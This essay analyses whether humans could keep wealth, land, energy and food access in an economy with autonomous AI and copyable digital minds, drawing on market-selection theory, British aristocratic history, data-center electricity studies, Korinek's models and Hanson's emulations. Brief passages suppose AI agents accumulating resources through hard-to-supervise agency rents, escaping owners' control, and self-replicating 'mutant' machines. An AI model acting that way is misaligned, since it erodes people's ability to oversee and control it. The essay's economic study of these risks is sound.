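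Inequality could make this worse. Companies pay for a stock market listing because it brings in many more buyers. If a few people owned nearly all the wealth, a listing would gain a company little beyond what Trammell and Patel call "everyone else's nickels". Small savers do have some exposure to private companies now, because listed companies own stakes in them, as Microsoft does in OpenAI.

Trammell sounded less worried in a 2026 interview with Patel. He said that well under 20 percent of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, is private, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably list before long. He added that AI might make the paperwork of going public much cheaper, and guessed that it would keep getting easier for ordinary people to own a slice of everything. Patel was more pessimistic, suggesting that index funds may have served savers unusually well for only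 a brief period, which has been ending for about five years as returns have concentrated in a few companies, many of them private.

Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, thought the answer depended on whether AI turned out more like electricity or social media. Electricity companies supply everyone, but most of the benefit went to the firms and households that use the power, whereas social media platforms kept most of the benefit themselves. A fund that holds ordinary companies will capture much of the gain from AI if every company can use a good model, but not if a few developers keep the best models to themselves.

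### Savers who never stop

Even if everybody could buy the same investments, whoever spent the smallest share of their wealth would own more and more of the total. A person and an AI system might start with equal fortunes and both earn 10 percent a year, with the person spending 4 percent of their fortune each year and the AI system half a percent. After 50 years, the person would have about 18 times their original fortune but only 16 percent of the pair's combined wealth.

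In the interview with Patel, Trammell said people differ in how soon they have enough. Someone who always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe, has a reason to keep saving after others start spending, and in the long run will own most of the wealth. Patel thought the same selection would apply to AI systems and to firms that use them, since whatever grows fastest eventually makes up most of the economy. Trammell said some rich people already seem to want unlimited wealth, but their fortunes haven't grown to dominate the economy because the owners die, and then their children squander the money or a foundation spends it. An owner that didn't die could avoid having its fortune dispersed in these ways.

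Imas replied that most people want wealth so that they will be admired, not for its own sake, and that the great industrialists of the past ended up building libraries. But when Patel and Trammell suggested that a handful of exceptions would be enough, he said he had no answer.

Economists have studied a version of this question under the name "market selection." In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, Blume and Easley (2006) asked which traders survive when a market runs forever. They assumed complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. In any efficient outcome of such a market, a trader's survival depends only on their patience and the accuracy of their beliefs.

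Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combined the two into a single number, the survival index:

survival index = log β − I

Here β is the discount factor, the weight a trader gives to next year's enjoyment compared with this year's. In Blume and Easley's simplest example, a trader saves the fraction β of his or her wealth each period and spends the rest. I measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth. For each possible event, the true probability is divided by the trader's estimate, and I is the average of the logarithms of these ratios, weighted by the true probabilities. Perfect beliefs give an I of zero. They proved that anyone whose index is below the highest in the market eventually vanishes, meaning that his or her consumption falls toward zero.

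Suppose a fair coin decides which of two assets pays out, and a trader thinks that heads will come up 60 percent of the time. The error in the trader's beliefs, I, is then about 0.02. If the trader's discount factor, β, is 0.99, this error reduces their long-run share of wealth as much as lowering β to 0.97 would. AI systems could well be both more accurate and more patient than people. People might close part of the gap in accuracy by paying for AI advice, but it is harder to see how they would close the gap in patience.

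This theorem assumes an upper limit on the economy's total output. Under that limit, a person whose share goes to zero also has their consumption go to zero. In a growing economy, though, a person's share can go to zero while their consumption rises, so the theorem does not prove that humans would starve. Blume and Easley also warned that the result may fail if the economy grows too quickly, which is what most forecasts of advanced AI predict.

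*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) gives an example of this. When total output grows without limit, survival also depends on how quickly each trader's satisfaction levels off as consumption rises. If growth is fast enough, a trader who would have vanished in a static economy can end up with nearly everything. *Market Selection* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2009) found that markets reliably eliminate bad forecasters if either total resources or traders' relative risk aversion is bounded, but that the result doesn't extend much further.

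When markets are incomplete, traders with mistaken beliefs can also outlast traders with accurate ones. An over-optimistic trader may save a great deal while his optimism drives up asset prices, which leads traders with accurate beliefs to sensibly spend rather than save.

Every trader in the model receives some income in every period, forever, so a trader whose consumption falls to zero must have sold the claim to that income in advance. Real people couldn't be ruined in this way unless the law let them sign away all their future income.

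So the theorems support the simpler point that equal access to investments would not keep shares equal if some owners save more than others, but they don't show that humans would become poor.

### British landowners after 1750

Millidge's main historical example is the landed aristocracy. Landowners dominated the economy and politics when industrialization began, and he thinks that in theory they were perfectly placed to own the new industries. Revolution or land reform dispossessed them in many countries. Britain is a better test of what happens when property rights are honored, because its landowners mostly kept their titles.

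By Piketty's estimates, farmland fell from nearly two thirds of Britain's national capital in the eighteenth century to less than 2 percent today. But landowners kept their land for a long time. The economic historian Eric L. Jones writes that by the 1870s a quarter of England lay in estates of more than 10,000 acres.

England's landowners also did not become poor during the Industrial Revolution. Lindert (1986) used records of property left at death, along with data on landownership and debts, to estimate English wealth back to 1670, and found that the average wealth of the top landed and merchant classes pulled further ahead of the middle classes during that century. Because the estimate combines merchants and landowners, it shows that the old elite as a whole didn't collapse, but not whether landowners kept up with the newly rich.

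From the 1870s, cheap grain from overseas pulled down farm rents and the value of farmland. *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) describes the older explanation of the aristocracy's decline, in which historians blamed its dependence on rents, lavish spending and contempt for commerce, with falling land values making things worse. This resembles Millidge's account, in which owners of the old form of capital fail to move into the new.

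Later work has weakened that explanation. Bond and Morton, in *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018*, examined the estates that hereditary peers (people with inherited titles such as duke or baron) left when they died. They found that the peers' decline began only after the First World War, some 40 years after land values started to fall. They also found no link between the peers' wealth and farmland prices, possibly because many peers had already invested in other things. The peers' share of national wealth shrank over the twentieth century, but so did the share of the rich in general, including people who had made their money in industry. If newcomers with better assets had outgrown the landowners, the industrial rich should have kept their share.

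Peers' recorded fortunes fell substantially, but they remained rich by ordinary standards, and some of the recorded fall reflects tax avoidance. According to an article in ZME Science, the writer Kevin Cahill concluded that the aristocracy and large estates still control a substantial part of Britain's land. However, many more landowning families had no title, and those that sold their land and dropped out of the upper class are harder to trace.

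Landowners also did well or badly depending on where their land was. Land of every kind still makes up about 54 percent of the United Kingdom's net worth, judging by official figures for 2024 relayed in an advocacy group's article, *United Kingdom*. Much of that value now lies under houses and offices. The Grosvenor family, whose fields became Mayfair and Belgravia in London, grew far richer than farming could have made them. Owners of rural wheat land had equally good titles but gained less.

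This history is somewhat reassuring for people who own property in a future with AI, but not for people who own nothing. Landowners lost their dominance over about two centuries without falling into poverty. But the imported grain that cut their rents also made bread cheaper, so their living costs fell along with their incomes. Humans may lack that advantage, because the inventions that dilute their wealth will not necessarily make food cheaper.

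### When a small share is dangerous

Millidge doesn't think dilution means poverty. He expects people who hold substantial capital and look after it to see high returns, and he thinks almost everyone might live in great abundance while the human share shrinks toward zero. He compares these people to the aristocrats' descendants, and supposes it is better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago.

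People would lose influence. An owner of 3.5 percent of everything can't outbid the owners of the rest for anything those owners want, and has few votes in the companies that run the economy. People may lose political power too. Patel has argued that humanity's whole stake in the future depends on its laws, contracts and property rights surviving. A reader replied that groups which lost all their economic power but kept their political power seem rare or nonexistent, and gave the European aristocracy as an example. Honoring property rights would rule out confiscation, the worst consequence, but it would not stop the new owners of most wealth from shaping taxes and regulations to suit themselves.

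Dilution threatens survival if people have to run down their wealth to live. Averages hide this, because a poor household spends a much larger fraction of its wealth than a rich one. Suppose that living costs $20,000 a year and assets return 10 percent. A household with $200,000 earns exactly what it needs. One with $250,000 can save some of its income each year, and has about $536,000 after 20 years. One with $150,000 earns only $15,000 in the first year and sells assets to cover the gap. It then earns less the next year and has to sell more, until it runs out of money within 15 years. This can happen even while the law protects every household's property equally and human wealth as a whole grows quickly.

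The other danger is that the price of necessities keeps pace with the economy. In the 20-year example, human wealth grows 6.7-fold, but if the price of food rises as fast as total wealth, by a factor of 190, humans can buy only 3.5 percent of the food they could buy at the start. This equals their share of total wealth, because they owned everything at the start and food prices rose in step with total wealth.

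## The price of land, energy and food

The third premise is that people can afford food, shelter and energy at the prices of the time. Automation should help, because most of what buyers pay for most goods goes to workers somewhere along the supply chain. Machines that cost less than workers can greatly lower the price of furniture, software or legal advice. But some goods also need resources that are in fixed supply. Food needs land, water and sunlight, and homes need land.

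Suppose a day's food costs $5, of which $4.50 pays for labor, machinery and transport and 50 cents is rent on farmland. If robots cut the $4.50 by 90%, the food costs 95 cents. If the rent then rises tenfold, the food costs $5.45, more than before the robots.

Farmland could become that much more expensive because an owner will not rent a field to a wheat farmer for less than somebody else would pay. At the world's average yield, a hectare of grain produces about 4 tonnes a year, worth about $800 at $200 a tonne. A solar farm that averages 10 watts per square meter would produce about 876,000 kilowatt-hours a year on the same hectare, worth about $26,000 at 3 cents each. The cost of the panels now takes up nearly all of that, so the solar company can't offer the landowner a high rent. If automation made panels ten times cheaper and new demand kept electricity at 3 cents, the company could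 pay over $20,000 a year in rent. A farmer would then have to charge nearly $6 a kilogram for grain to match the offer, compared with 20 cents now.

This is an extreme case, because builders would normally cover deserts before wheat fields, and the extra panels would lower the price of electricity. Only an enormous demand for power would keep the price up.

People also consume some fixed resources directly, such as land. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) considers an economy in which machines can make more of everything that production needs, so wages still buy as many manufactured goods as before. Workers could be worse off even then, because they would compete with rich people for land near city centers, and many would end up living farther out and commuting longer.

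### How much land an income can rent

Call the economy's total yearly income Y, and let landowners receive the fraction c of it as rent, so that renting all the land for a year costs cY. A group of people receives the fraction s of all income and spends the fraction f of what it receives on land, which comes to fsY. If everyone pays the same rent for land of the same quality, the group can rent this fraction of all land:

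fsY / cY = f × s ÷ c

The amount of land a group can rent depends on its share of total income, not on the size of that total. If the economy grows a thousandfold and the group keeps its share, its income grows a thousandfold, but so does the rent on every field. The group can then buy a thousand times as much of whatever machines produce, but can rent only as much land as before. This is the main weakness in the reply that a tiny share of an enormous economy will be plenty.

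In the earlier 20-year example, humans ended up with 3.5 percent of all wealth. Suppose that brings them 3.5 percent of all income, they spend half of their income on land, and land rent makes up 30 percent of all income. They could then rent 0.5 × 0.035 ÷ 0.3, or about 6 percent of the world's land. Farmers now grow crops on about 12 percent of the world's land outside Antarctica, or 1.6 billion of 13 billion hectares. So although their incomes would have risen nearly sevenfold, humans could rent only about half as much land as they now use for crops, and they would have to fit their homes and pastures into it too.

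The formula measures land by its rental value rather than its area, so people could rent more acres of poor land or fewer acres of good land. It also assumes that land goes to the highest bidder and that no one sets any aside for human use.

The assumed 30 percent is high by present standards. The 5 percent that Trammell and Patel give for natural resources comes from *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size* (Eden and Kuruc, 2024), which counts cropland, pasture, timber, and underground minerals and fuels. The paper excludes land under cities, so the figure for all land would be higher. With c at 5 percent instead of 30, the same humans could rent 35 percent of the land, which would be ample.

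According to Eden and Kuruc, the resource share has shown no trend for half a century, although the world's population doubled over that time. They take this as strong evidence that the share won't grow much in the long run. But they also rely on the human population being unlikely to go far outside the range of past experience, and the number of AI workers could grow far beyond that range because AI minds can be copied.

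Whether c stays constant depends on how easily other inputs can replace land, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. The elasticity is one if producers use 1 percent less land relative to other inputs when land becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to them. Land's fraction of income then stays constant, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula. If producers can substitute more easily than this, the elasticity is above one, and land's fraction falls as the number of machines and workers grows. If they can substitute less easily, the elasticity is below one and the fraction rises.

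In the table, land initially earns 5 percent of income, all other inputs increase by a factor of 190, and the amount of land stays the same. In each row, people receive 3.5 percent of income and spend half of it on land.

| Elasticity of substitution | Land's fraction of income afterwards | Land these people can rent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (easy to replace) | 0.4 percent | As much as they want |
| 1 | 5 percent | 35 percent |
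| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 91 percent | 2 percent |

In the first row, people could rent as much land as they now farm for little more than 1 percent of their income. In the last row, half their income would rent only about a sixth of that area.

Nobody knows which row describes an automated economy, and the answer could change as the economy grows. Producers can at first save land in many ways, such as building upward, farming under glass and putting solar panels in deserts. Each method has limits, and no invention can make food that holds more energy than went into producing it. Korinek and Stiglitz find that if land becomes the bottleneck and is hard to replace, its share of income rises over time, all technical progress eventually goes into getting more out of land, and the economy can grow no faster than that progress allows.

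### What a person needs

An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day uses energy at a rate of about 116 watts. At that rate, all 8.2 billion people use just under one terawatt (a trillion watts). The Earth receives about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, but crops capture it very inefficiently. At average yields, a square meter of grain provides only about 0.19 watts of food energy, averaged over the year.

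Producers can instead make food from electricity. One method uses electric current to split water and feeds the hydrogen to bacteria, along with carbon dioxide and ammonia. The bacteria multiply and are dried into a protein-rich flour. Solar Foods, a Finnish company, already makes a protein powder this way. A complete diet would need other processes to supply fats and carbohydrates. The figures below assume that a fifth of the electricity ends up as energy in food.

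| Source of food | Food energy per square meter | Land per person |
|---|---|---|
| Grain at the world's average yield | 0.19 watts | About 620 m² |
| Electricity from an ordinary solar farm (10 watts per m²) | 2 watts | About 58 m² |
| Electricity from tightly packed panels (30 watts per m²) | 6 watts | About 19 m² |

These are minimum areas for calories alone, with no allowance for waste, meat or vegetables. Today's cropland amounts to about 1,950 square meters per person, and pasture covers about twice that area.

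If today's population rented 6 percent of the land, each person would have about 925 square meters, enough to grow a diet of grain with a little left over for a home. After 40 years in the same example, when the human share has fallen to about 0.13 percent, each person could rent only about 33 square meters. People who depended on grain would starve, while those who ate electric food could survive if they packed the solar panels tightly, but they would have almost no space for anything else. Making food from ordinary solar farms cuts the land a person needs about elevenfold, but at the example's rates the human share falls by that much in about 14 years. Better food technology can therefore only postpone the problem if the human share keeps shrinking.

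Food is a small part of the energy people use. Counting all fuels, the average person uses about 2,400 watts, about twenty times the energy in an adult's food. People could live on much less, but someone in a cold climate needs heat as well as food.

Energy use still has a great deal of room to grow. Korinek and Stiglitz put human energy use at about 0.1 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, but this seems about ten times too high, since people use roughly 20 terawatts out of 174,000. About a fifth of the world's land is barren. Covered with ordinary solar farms, it would supply around 280 terawatts, about 80 times the electricity the world now generates. If demand for electricity grew 5 percent a year, panels would fill that land in about 90 years, but at 30 percent a year they would fill it in about 17. How soon machines compete with farmers for good land therefore depends mostly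 on how fast the economy grows.

The Sun emits over two billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts, so moving computers and factories into space could relieve the pressure on land. Korinek and Stiglitz also allow that AI might lift each resource limit in turn, much as people seem to have escaped the limits of fossil fuels. The formula would still apply, but to a much larger total. In the example, the human share falls so fast that usable resources would have to grow about 18 percent a year to keep each person's portion the same. The supply of land on Earth can't grow, but energy in space could grow that fast for a long time, though not forever. An economy whose energy use rose 30 percent a year from today's 20 terawatts would use up the Sun's entire output in about 117 years.

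If each of today's 8.2 billion people used 10,000 watts, as Americans roughly do, they would need about 82 terawatts in total, which is less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. Even a tiny human share would cover this if people could buy energy from space at the same price as everyone else, but they may not be able to. Someone would have to send the energy to Earth or move people to where it is, and land on Earth could stay expensive if machines also had reasons to be there. Humans own nearly all the land on Earth, but they own none of the sunlight in space and have no guarantee of getting a share of it.

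### Who collects the rent

The best reply to the formula is that expensive land makes landowners rich, and almost all landowners today are human. In Barnett's model, landowners gain as wages fall, and Korinek and Stiglitz likewise find that the owners of a fixed resource eventually collect all the rents. If those owners are people, the rise in rents that makes food more expensive also raises their income.

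The reply shows that the 6 percent figure can arise only if humans have sold most of their land. If land earned 30 percent of all income and humans owned all of it, they would receive at least 30 percent of income, not 3.5 percent. If they receive only 3.5 percent, they can own at most 12 percent of the land, because the rent on any more would exceed their income. So in the example, humans have sold at least 88 percent of their land.

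In general, if humans own the fraction h of all land, their share of income can't fall below h × c. The rent they receive would be enough to rent the same amount of land, or they could use their own land themselves. If machines replace land easily, c and the minimum share fall, but land is then cheap. If land becomes the bottleneck, c rises toward 100 percent, and so does landowners' share of income. In the last row of the table, humans would receive at least 91 percent of all income if they still owned all the land.

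Rising land prices can't starve a family that lives on its own farm and eats what it grows. Like the Bengal sharecroppers, such a family would not depend on the market for food. A hectare of average grain land provides enough calories for about 16 people. With its own solar panels, the family could also run its machines and make nitrogen fertilizer from air and water. It would still have to buy spare parts, but automation makes goods of this kind cheap.

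This reply is strong for humans as a group but weak for the many people who own no land. Suppose land earns 30 percent of the world's income, and a billion landless people together receive 0.05 percent and spend all of it on renting land. They could rent about 217 square meters each, roughly a third of what a grain diet requires. The landowners who collect their rent may be human too, and total human income may be higher than ever, but property law does not oblige the owners to share it. Many governments own large amounts of land and could rent it out for everyone's benefit, but that would be a political decision. Korinek and Stiglitz note that a tax on a fixed resource discourages no one from producing it, which matters for any plan to support the landless.

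A person can also own land through a company, but this claim is less secure than a title to a farm. If the company sells new shares to AI investors to pay for expansion, its existing shareholders own a smaller part of its land.

Korinek and Stiglitz expect machines at first to need scarce things that people have little use for, such as silicon, so people gain from trading with them. In their account, the machines later multiply, and competition for land and energy gradually makes both "increasingly unaffordable for regular humans". The human population could then shrink even without starvation, because people might decide they can't afford to give children enough space and schooling, and have too few to replace themselves.

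Korinek and Stiglitz also think people could avoid this outcome. Humans begin with some of the scarce resources, and if they could not transfer them, they could keep using them however high the price rose. Otherwise, owners would be tempted to sell and could lawfully lose everything. They add that energy needs different treatment from land because using it destroys it. A family can farm the same field forever but will eventually empty an oil well, so Korinek and Stiglitz suggest giving people permanent rights to a flow of energy. Owners of sunny land already have something similar.

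### Data centers and electricity bills

Large new buyers are already competing with households for electricity, and economists have begun to measure the effect. Companies can build more power plants, but that takes years, so the supply is nearly fixed in the meantime. The economists' measurements help show what happens when demand grows faster than companies can add supply.

The clearest price rise is on the grid that PJM Interconnection manages for 67 million people across 13 US states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available in a future year. For the year beginning in June 2024, the price was $28.92 per megawatt per day. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that the price jumped to $269.92 in the next auction and reached $329.17, $333.44 and $325.00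 in the three after that. A price cap kept it from going higher in those last three auctions.

If a household adds 3 kilowatts to peak demand and its supplier buys all its capacity at auction, a price of $325 comes to about $30 a month, compared with less than $3 at the old price. Capacity is only one part of the bill. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reported an estimate by PJM's independent market monitor that data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction. The monitor attributed $29.4 billion to them over the last four auctions, or 46 percent of all charges. An earlier Utility Dive report attributed $6.5 billion of the charges from the December 2025 auction to data centers, including about $6.2 billion for data centers that companies had not yet built. Forecast demand was therefore raising customers' charges, and some of those data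 centers may never open.

High prices are supposed to attract new power plants, but so far they have not attracted enough. PJM (2026) announced that the July auction left it 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability requirement. Before the last two auctions, the whole region had never fallen short. Lahvis and colleagues blame slow permits, a worldwide shortage of equipment, and investors' uncertainty about whether demand will last and what rules will govern later auctions. Average electricity bills in New Jersey rose between 17 and 20 percent in 2025, partly because of capacity prices.

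The extra money went to the owners of power plants, much as Korinek and Stiglitz's model predicts for any scarce resource. PJM notes that suppliers don't pay the auction price for power from their own plants or power bought under long contracts, so they resemble the family with its own farm.

Studies of the whole country reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that data centers lowered residential rates. Developers may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap, so simply comparing states could mislead. Watten and colleagues instead predicted where data centers would go from the length of the interstate highways planned for each state in 1947, which recent electricity prices could not have influenced. They found that a 10 percent increase in data-center capacity lowered residential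 rates by about 0.4 percent. Between 2019 and 2024, the average customer lived in a state where capacity grew 160 percent, which works out to rates about 6 percent lower than they would otherwise have been.

They attribute this to the grid's large fixed costs. Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on wires and plants, sells a billion kilowatt-hours and pays 4 cents for fuel per kilowatt-hour. It has to charge 14 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. If a data center buys another 200 million kilowatt-hours and fuel rises to 4.5 cents, the utility can charge everyone about 12.8 cents. New plants may also be cheaper per unit than old ones.

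The highway data only weakly predict data centers. Economists usually want an F-statistic of at least 10, and here it is 7.8. Watten and colleagues therefore used a test that remains valid with weak predictors, and it still ruled out a rise in electricity prices. A more serious concern is that highways may also affect electricity prices by attracting warehouses and factories, which use power too. Adjusting for each state's population and output may not remove that effect.

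According to the American Public Power Association, an analysis by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that electricity prices fell after inflation in the states where demand grew most between 2019 and 2024, and generally rose where demand shrank. The consultancy E3 noted in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) that this result did not hold in the PJM region. It also cited a Georgia Tech working paper that found a small rise in rates, on average, after the first data center arrived in a county.

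Both sets of findings can be true if new demand lowers prices when utilities have spare capacity or can add more cheaply, and raises prices otherwise. Watten and colleagues say that supply constraints could reverse their result, and their data end in 2024, before the high PJM prices took effect. Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, in *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, reports that average residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, although this alone doesn't show that data centers caused the increase.

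Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modeled how 371 announced data-center projects could affect household electricity prices in Texas. The projects would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. The researchers simulated the grid from May to October under the weather of five past years. In the main case, which uses the weather of 2023, households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, and the increase ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across the five years. About two thirds of the main increase comes from higher wholesale prices, and the rest pays for transmission lines. If companies can build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase in the model falls to 0.92 cents.

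These results come from a model, and many announced projects may never open. But even a quarter of the planned demand produced more than half of the wholesale increase. The gap between 1.64 and 0.92 cents suggests that the location of power plants matters more than any shortage of energy. Land is not the constraint either, since solar farms supplying all the electricity for those data centers would cover about 3,500 square kilometers, or half a percent of Texas. For now, households are competing with data centers for power plants and wires, and companies can build more of both.

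A similar shortage began in late 2025, when manufacturers shifted production toward the memory chips that AI servers use and ordinary memory became scarce and expensive. In December, Micron, one of the three largest producers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. Chipmakers can relieve that shortage within a few years by building factories, and households can put off buying computers until then.

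## Competition among minds that can be copied

Manufacturers can end a shortage of memory chips by building factories, but nobody can make more land. If chips can run digital minds that earn and spend money, each new chip factory also adds bidders for the same land. Here, "digital minds" means AI systems and computer emulations of human brains that act for themselves, can own things and are as easy to copy as a file.

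In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population tends to outgrow output until wages fall close to subsistence, a state now called the Malthusian condition. Rich countries have escaped it for about two centuries, because output grew faster than population and people chose to have fewer children than they could feed. Digital minds could multiply much faster than people, and whoever copies them may not limit their numbers. Rapid copying would clearly hurt people who live on wages, but its effect on people who live on property is less obvious, since they have no wage to lose.

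### How copying lowers wages and raises rents

The mechanism has four steps:

1. A firm with one good digital accountant can get another by copying a file. The copy needs no childhood or schooling, so it costs only the computer, power and cooling that it runs on.
2. Somebody profits from making another copy as long as the copy earns more than this running cost. That could be the firm, an investor, or the accountant itself if it wants more minds like it to exist.
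3. Every copy adds to the supply of labor, which lowers wages in the way Barnett describes. Copying stops paying only when the wage has fallen to the running cost.
4. More workers now use the same land, so each hectare produces more and its owner can charge more for it.

In a hypothetical economy, 100 people work on a fixed amount of land. Output in thousands of dollars is 600 times the square root of the number of workers, and workers and landowners each receive half. Giving landowners half exaggerates land's present importance but keeps the arithmetic simple. A person needs $10,000 a year to live, and a digital mind that works as well as a person costs $3,000 a year to run.

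| | Before copying | After copying stops |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 100 | 10,000, of whom 9,900 are digital |
| Total output | $6 million | $60 million |
| Wage | $30,000 | $3,000 |
| Total rent | $3 million | $30 million |
| Income of a worker who owns a hundredth of the land | $60,000 | $303,000 |
| Income of a worker who owns no land | $30,000 | $3,000 |

The same process makes the landowner five times richer and starves the landless worker.

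Copies can multiply even if nobody wants a crowded world. Bill Woolsey, commenting on a 2016 post on the economics blog Econlib, doubted that anyone would want to make so many. He wrote that humans multiply because they want sex and families, whereas software has no such drive, and that it would be irrational to build computers just to run more free software. But each copy is profitable for whoever makes it, and the makers don't bear the cost of the lower wage that everyone else then earns. The same is true if humans own all the copies, since an owner also gains from adding copies until another one's output would only cover its upkeep.

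Some machines might also multiply without being profitable. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a model by the economists Ely and Szentes in which machines can make either goods for humans or more machines. A few "mutant" machines tend to more than replace themselves. If buyers can't reliably tell them from well-behaved machines, prices no longer direct resources to their best use.

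### Korinek's two populations

Anton Korinek, Stiglitz's co-author, worked out how humans and machines would compete for a fixed resource in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), a set of slides for an economics conference. Economists usually treat humans as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek treats them alike. Both supply labor, and both absorb goods, such as food or electricity, to maintain themselves and multiply. Each population follows the same kind of rule:

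next period's population = G(x) × this period's population

Here x is the amount of goods each member absorbs, and G is a growth function that differs between humans and machines. At subsistence, written s, G equals 1 and the population stays the same size. Above subsistence it grows, and below it shrinks. In Korinek's simplest example, output is

Y = Tᵅ · (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)¹⁻ᵅ

T is the fixed resource, such as land or energy. Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of humans and machines, Aₕ and Aₘ are the amounts of work each human and each machine does, and α is the fraction of output that goes to the owners of T. Adding the two kinds of labor together means that machines can replace humans completely.

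When people and machines live on wages alone, the outcome depends on how much work each does per dollar of upkeep. Machines multiply until their wage equals their upkeep, so humans can survive on wages only if their work per dollar of upkeep, Aₕ/sₕ, is at least as large as the machines', Aₘ/sₘ. In the invented economy, a person needs $10,000 a year to do a job that a machine does on $3,000. Machines therefore multiply until the job pays $3,000 a year, which is too little for humans who own nothing to live on.

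Rent changes this result. Korinek considers every combination of human and machine numbers that could last, and finds that ownership of the fixed resource, T, determines which one the economy reaches. At one extreme, which he calls the Malthusian maximum for humans, humans receive all the rent as well as their wages, and machines earn only their upkeep. At the other extreme, machines receive all the rent. In between, they share ownership. Korinek takes ownership as given and works out how many humans and machines it can support, so the model doesn't predict who will own T.

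With no machines, the land in the invented economy could support 3,600 people at subsistence. If people own all the land and use machines, it could support about 4,290. If machines own all the land, about 40,000 of them could live on it, and a human would earn $1,500 a year and starve. Productive enough machines therefore let the land support more humans, provided that humans collect the rent. But each of the 4,290 would have just $10,000 a year, while 100 people who owned the same land would have $303,000 each.

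Korinek then lets machines become more and more productive, and concludes that humans' wages and numbers both fall toward zero unless one of three conditions holds:

- Humans stay at their Malthusian maximum, which he describes as no property rights for the machines.
- Machines have no use for any of the fixed resources needed to make the goods that humans consume.
- Machines cannot do without human labor for something essential to them.

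Full automation rules out the last condition, and machines would probably want land and energy, which rules out the second. The first seems stricter than necessary. If the 100 people owned only half of the land and machines owned the other half, each person would still receive about $227,000 a year. Their rent would also rise as the machines improved, because in this simple version a fixed share of the land always earns a fixed share of total output. Humans would die out in this version only if they lost the land.

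Machines could acquire the land lawfully. In a later set of slides, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), Korinek lists ways machines could accumulate resources under present property rights, including greater productivity, greater patience and agency rents, which are the gains an owner has to leave to a manager who is better informed and hard to supervise. He sees large technology companies as an early example, because they spend heavily on maintaining and improving themselves while their shareholders have little control.

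### Hanson's emulations and Caplan's objection

Hanson described a society in this condition in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, short for emulation, is a scan of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer and has that person's habits of mind. Hanson assumes that ems arrive before other kinds of AI can match people, and that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. Once engineers have scanned about 1,000 people who compete for jobs, and found useful ways to adjust their minds, he expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of the hardware and utilities that an em needs. Ems would work perhaps 12 hours of each day as they experience it. Their income would barely cover their running costs, though they need not feel hunger, sickness or pain.

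Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks and nearly all humans to stop earning wages. In an interview for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he said humans would collectively be rich and get richer fast. Ems would crowd into a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to people, at least for a while. That would keep machines away from most farmland, which would nearly meet Korinek's second condition, but only while the ems stayed in their cities.

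The era might last only a year or two of calendar time. A typical em would run about 1,000 times faster than a human, so it would experience a thousand years or more in that time. Hanson says he does not know what would come next. Replying to a critic in the Overcoming Bias post *Caplan on Age of Em*, he wrote that a comfortable retirement for humans was a reasonable hope but that he could offer few guarantees. Because his account covers only this era, that hope extends to only a small part of a human life.

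The critic was Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist and colleague of Hanson's. They had discussed the subject years earlier, and Caplan summed up their agreement on Econlib (2011) as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". Julian Simon was an economist who argued that a growing population makes people richer. Caplan accepted that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but he expected humans to live above that level because they would also own land, capital and vast numbers of robots, while robots would have only their wages.

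When the book came out, Caplan objected on Econlib (2016) to Hanson's description of humans as marginalized. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, he wrote, nobody would call them marginalized, because they would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge". In a second Econlib post (2016), he asked whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble cars.

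Caplan's slogan is about humans and robots, but his argument separates owners from workers, as ThinkProgress' *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* pointed out. It summarized the result as plenty for capital and subsistence for labor. Hanson wrote in his book that humans without assets, charity, government support or a talent for theft would probably starve. Caplan quoted this passage in *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, and replied "Agree," so neither of them thinks that being human is enough to protect someone from starvation.

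Hanson and Caplan disagreed about whether humans would keep all of the wealth. Hanson expected human wealth to grow rapidly but become a small fraction of the total, because humans would invest badly, spend too much and react too slowly. An em running at 1,000 times human speed would live through about 83 years in the month a person waits for a bank statement. Caplan thought humans would hold 100 percent forever, because they would own the ems and the ems would own nothing. He expected owners to copy docile workaholics. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that the most productive people he knew were nothing like that. He also told a reader that control is not always easy, and gave stockholders' weak control of public companies as an example.

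Who owns the ems matters less for people's income than the argument suggests. A copy that earns only its upkeep makes no profit for an owner and, if it is free, can't save anything. Hanson similarly writes in his book that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning em slaves, and Korinek notes that humans at their maximum could either own the machines or live beside free machines with no money. Robots are therefore the weakest item on Caplan's list of what humans would own. Competition would push the return on a robot down to ordinary interest on the cost of building it, whereas land would keep earning more.

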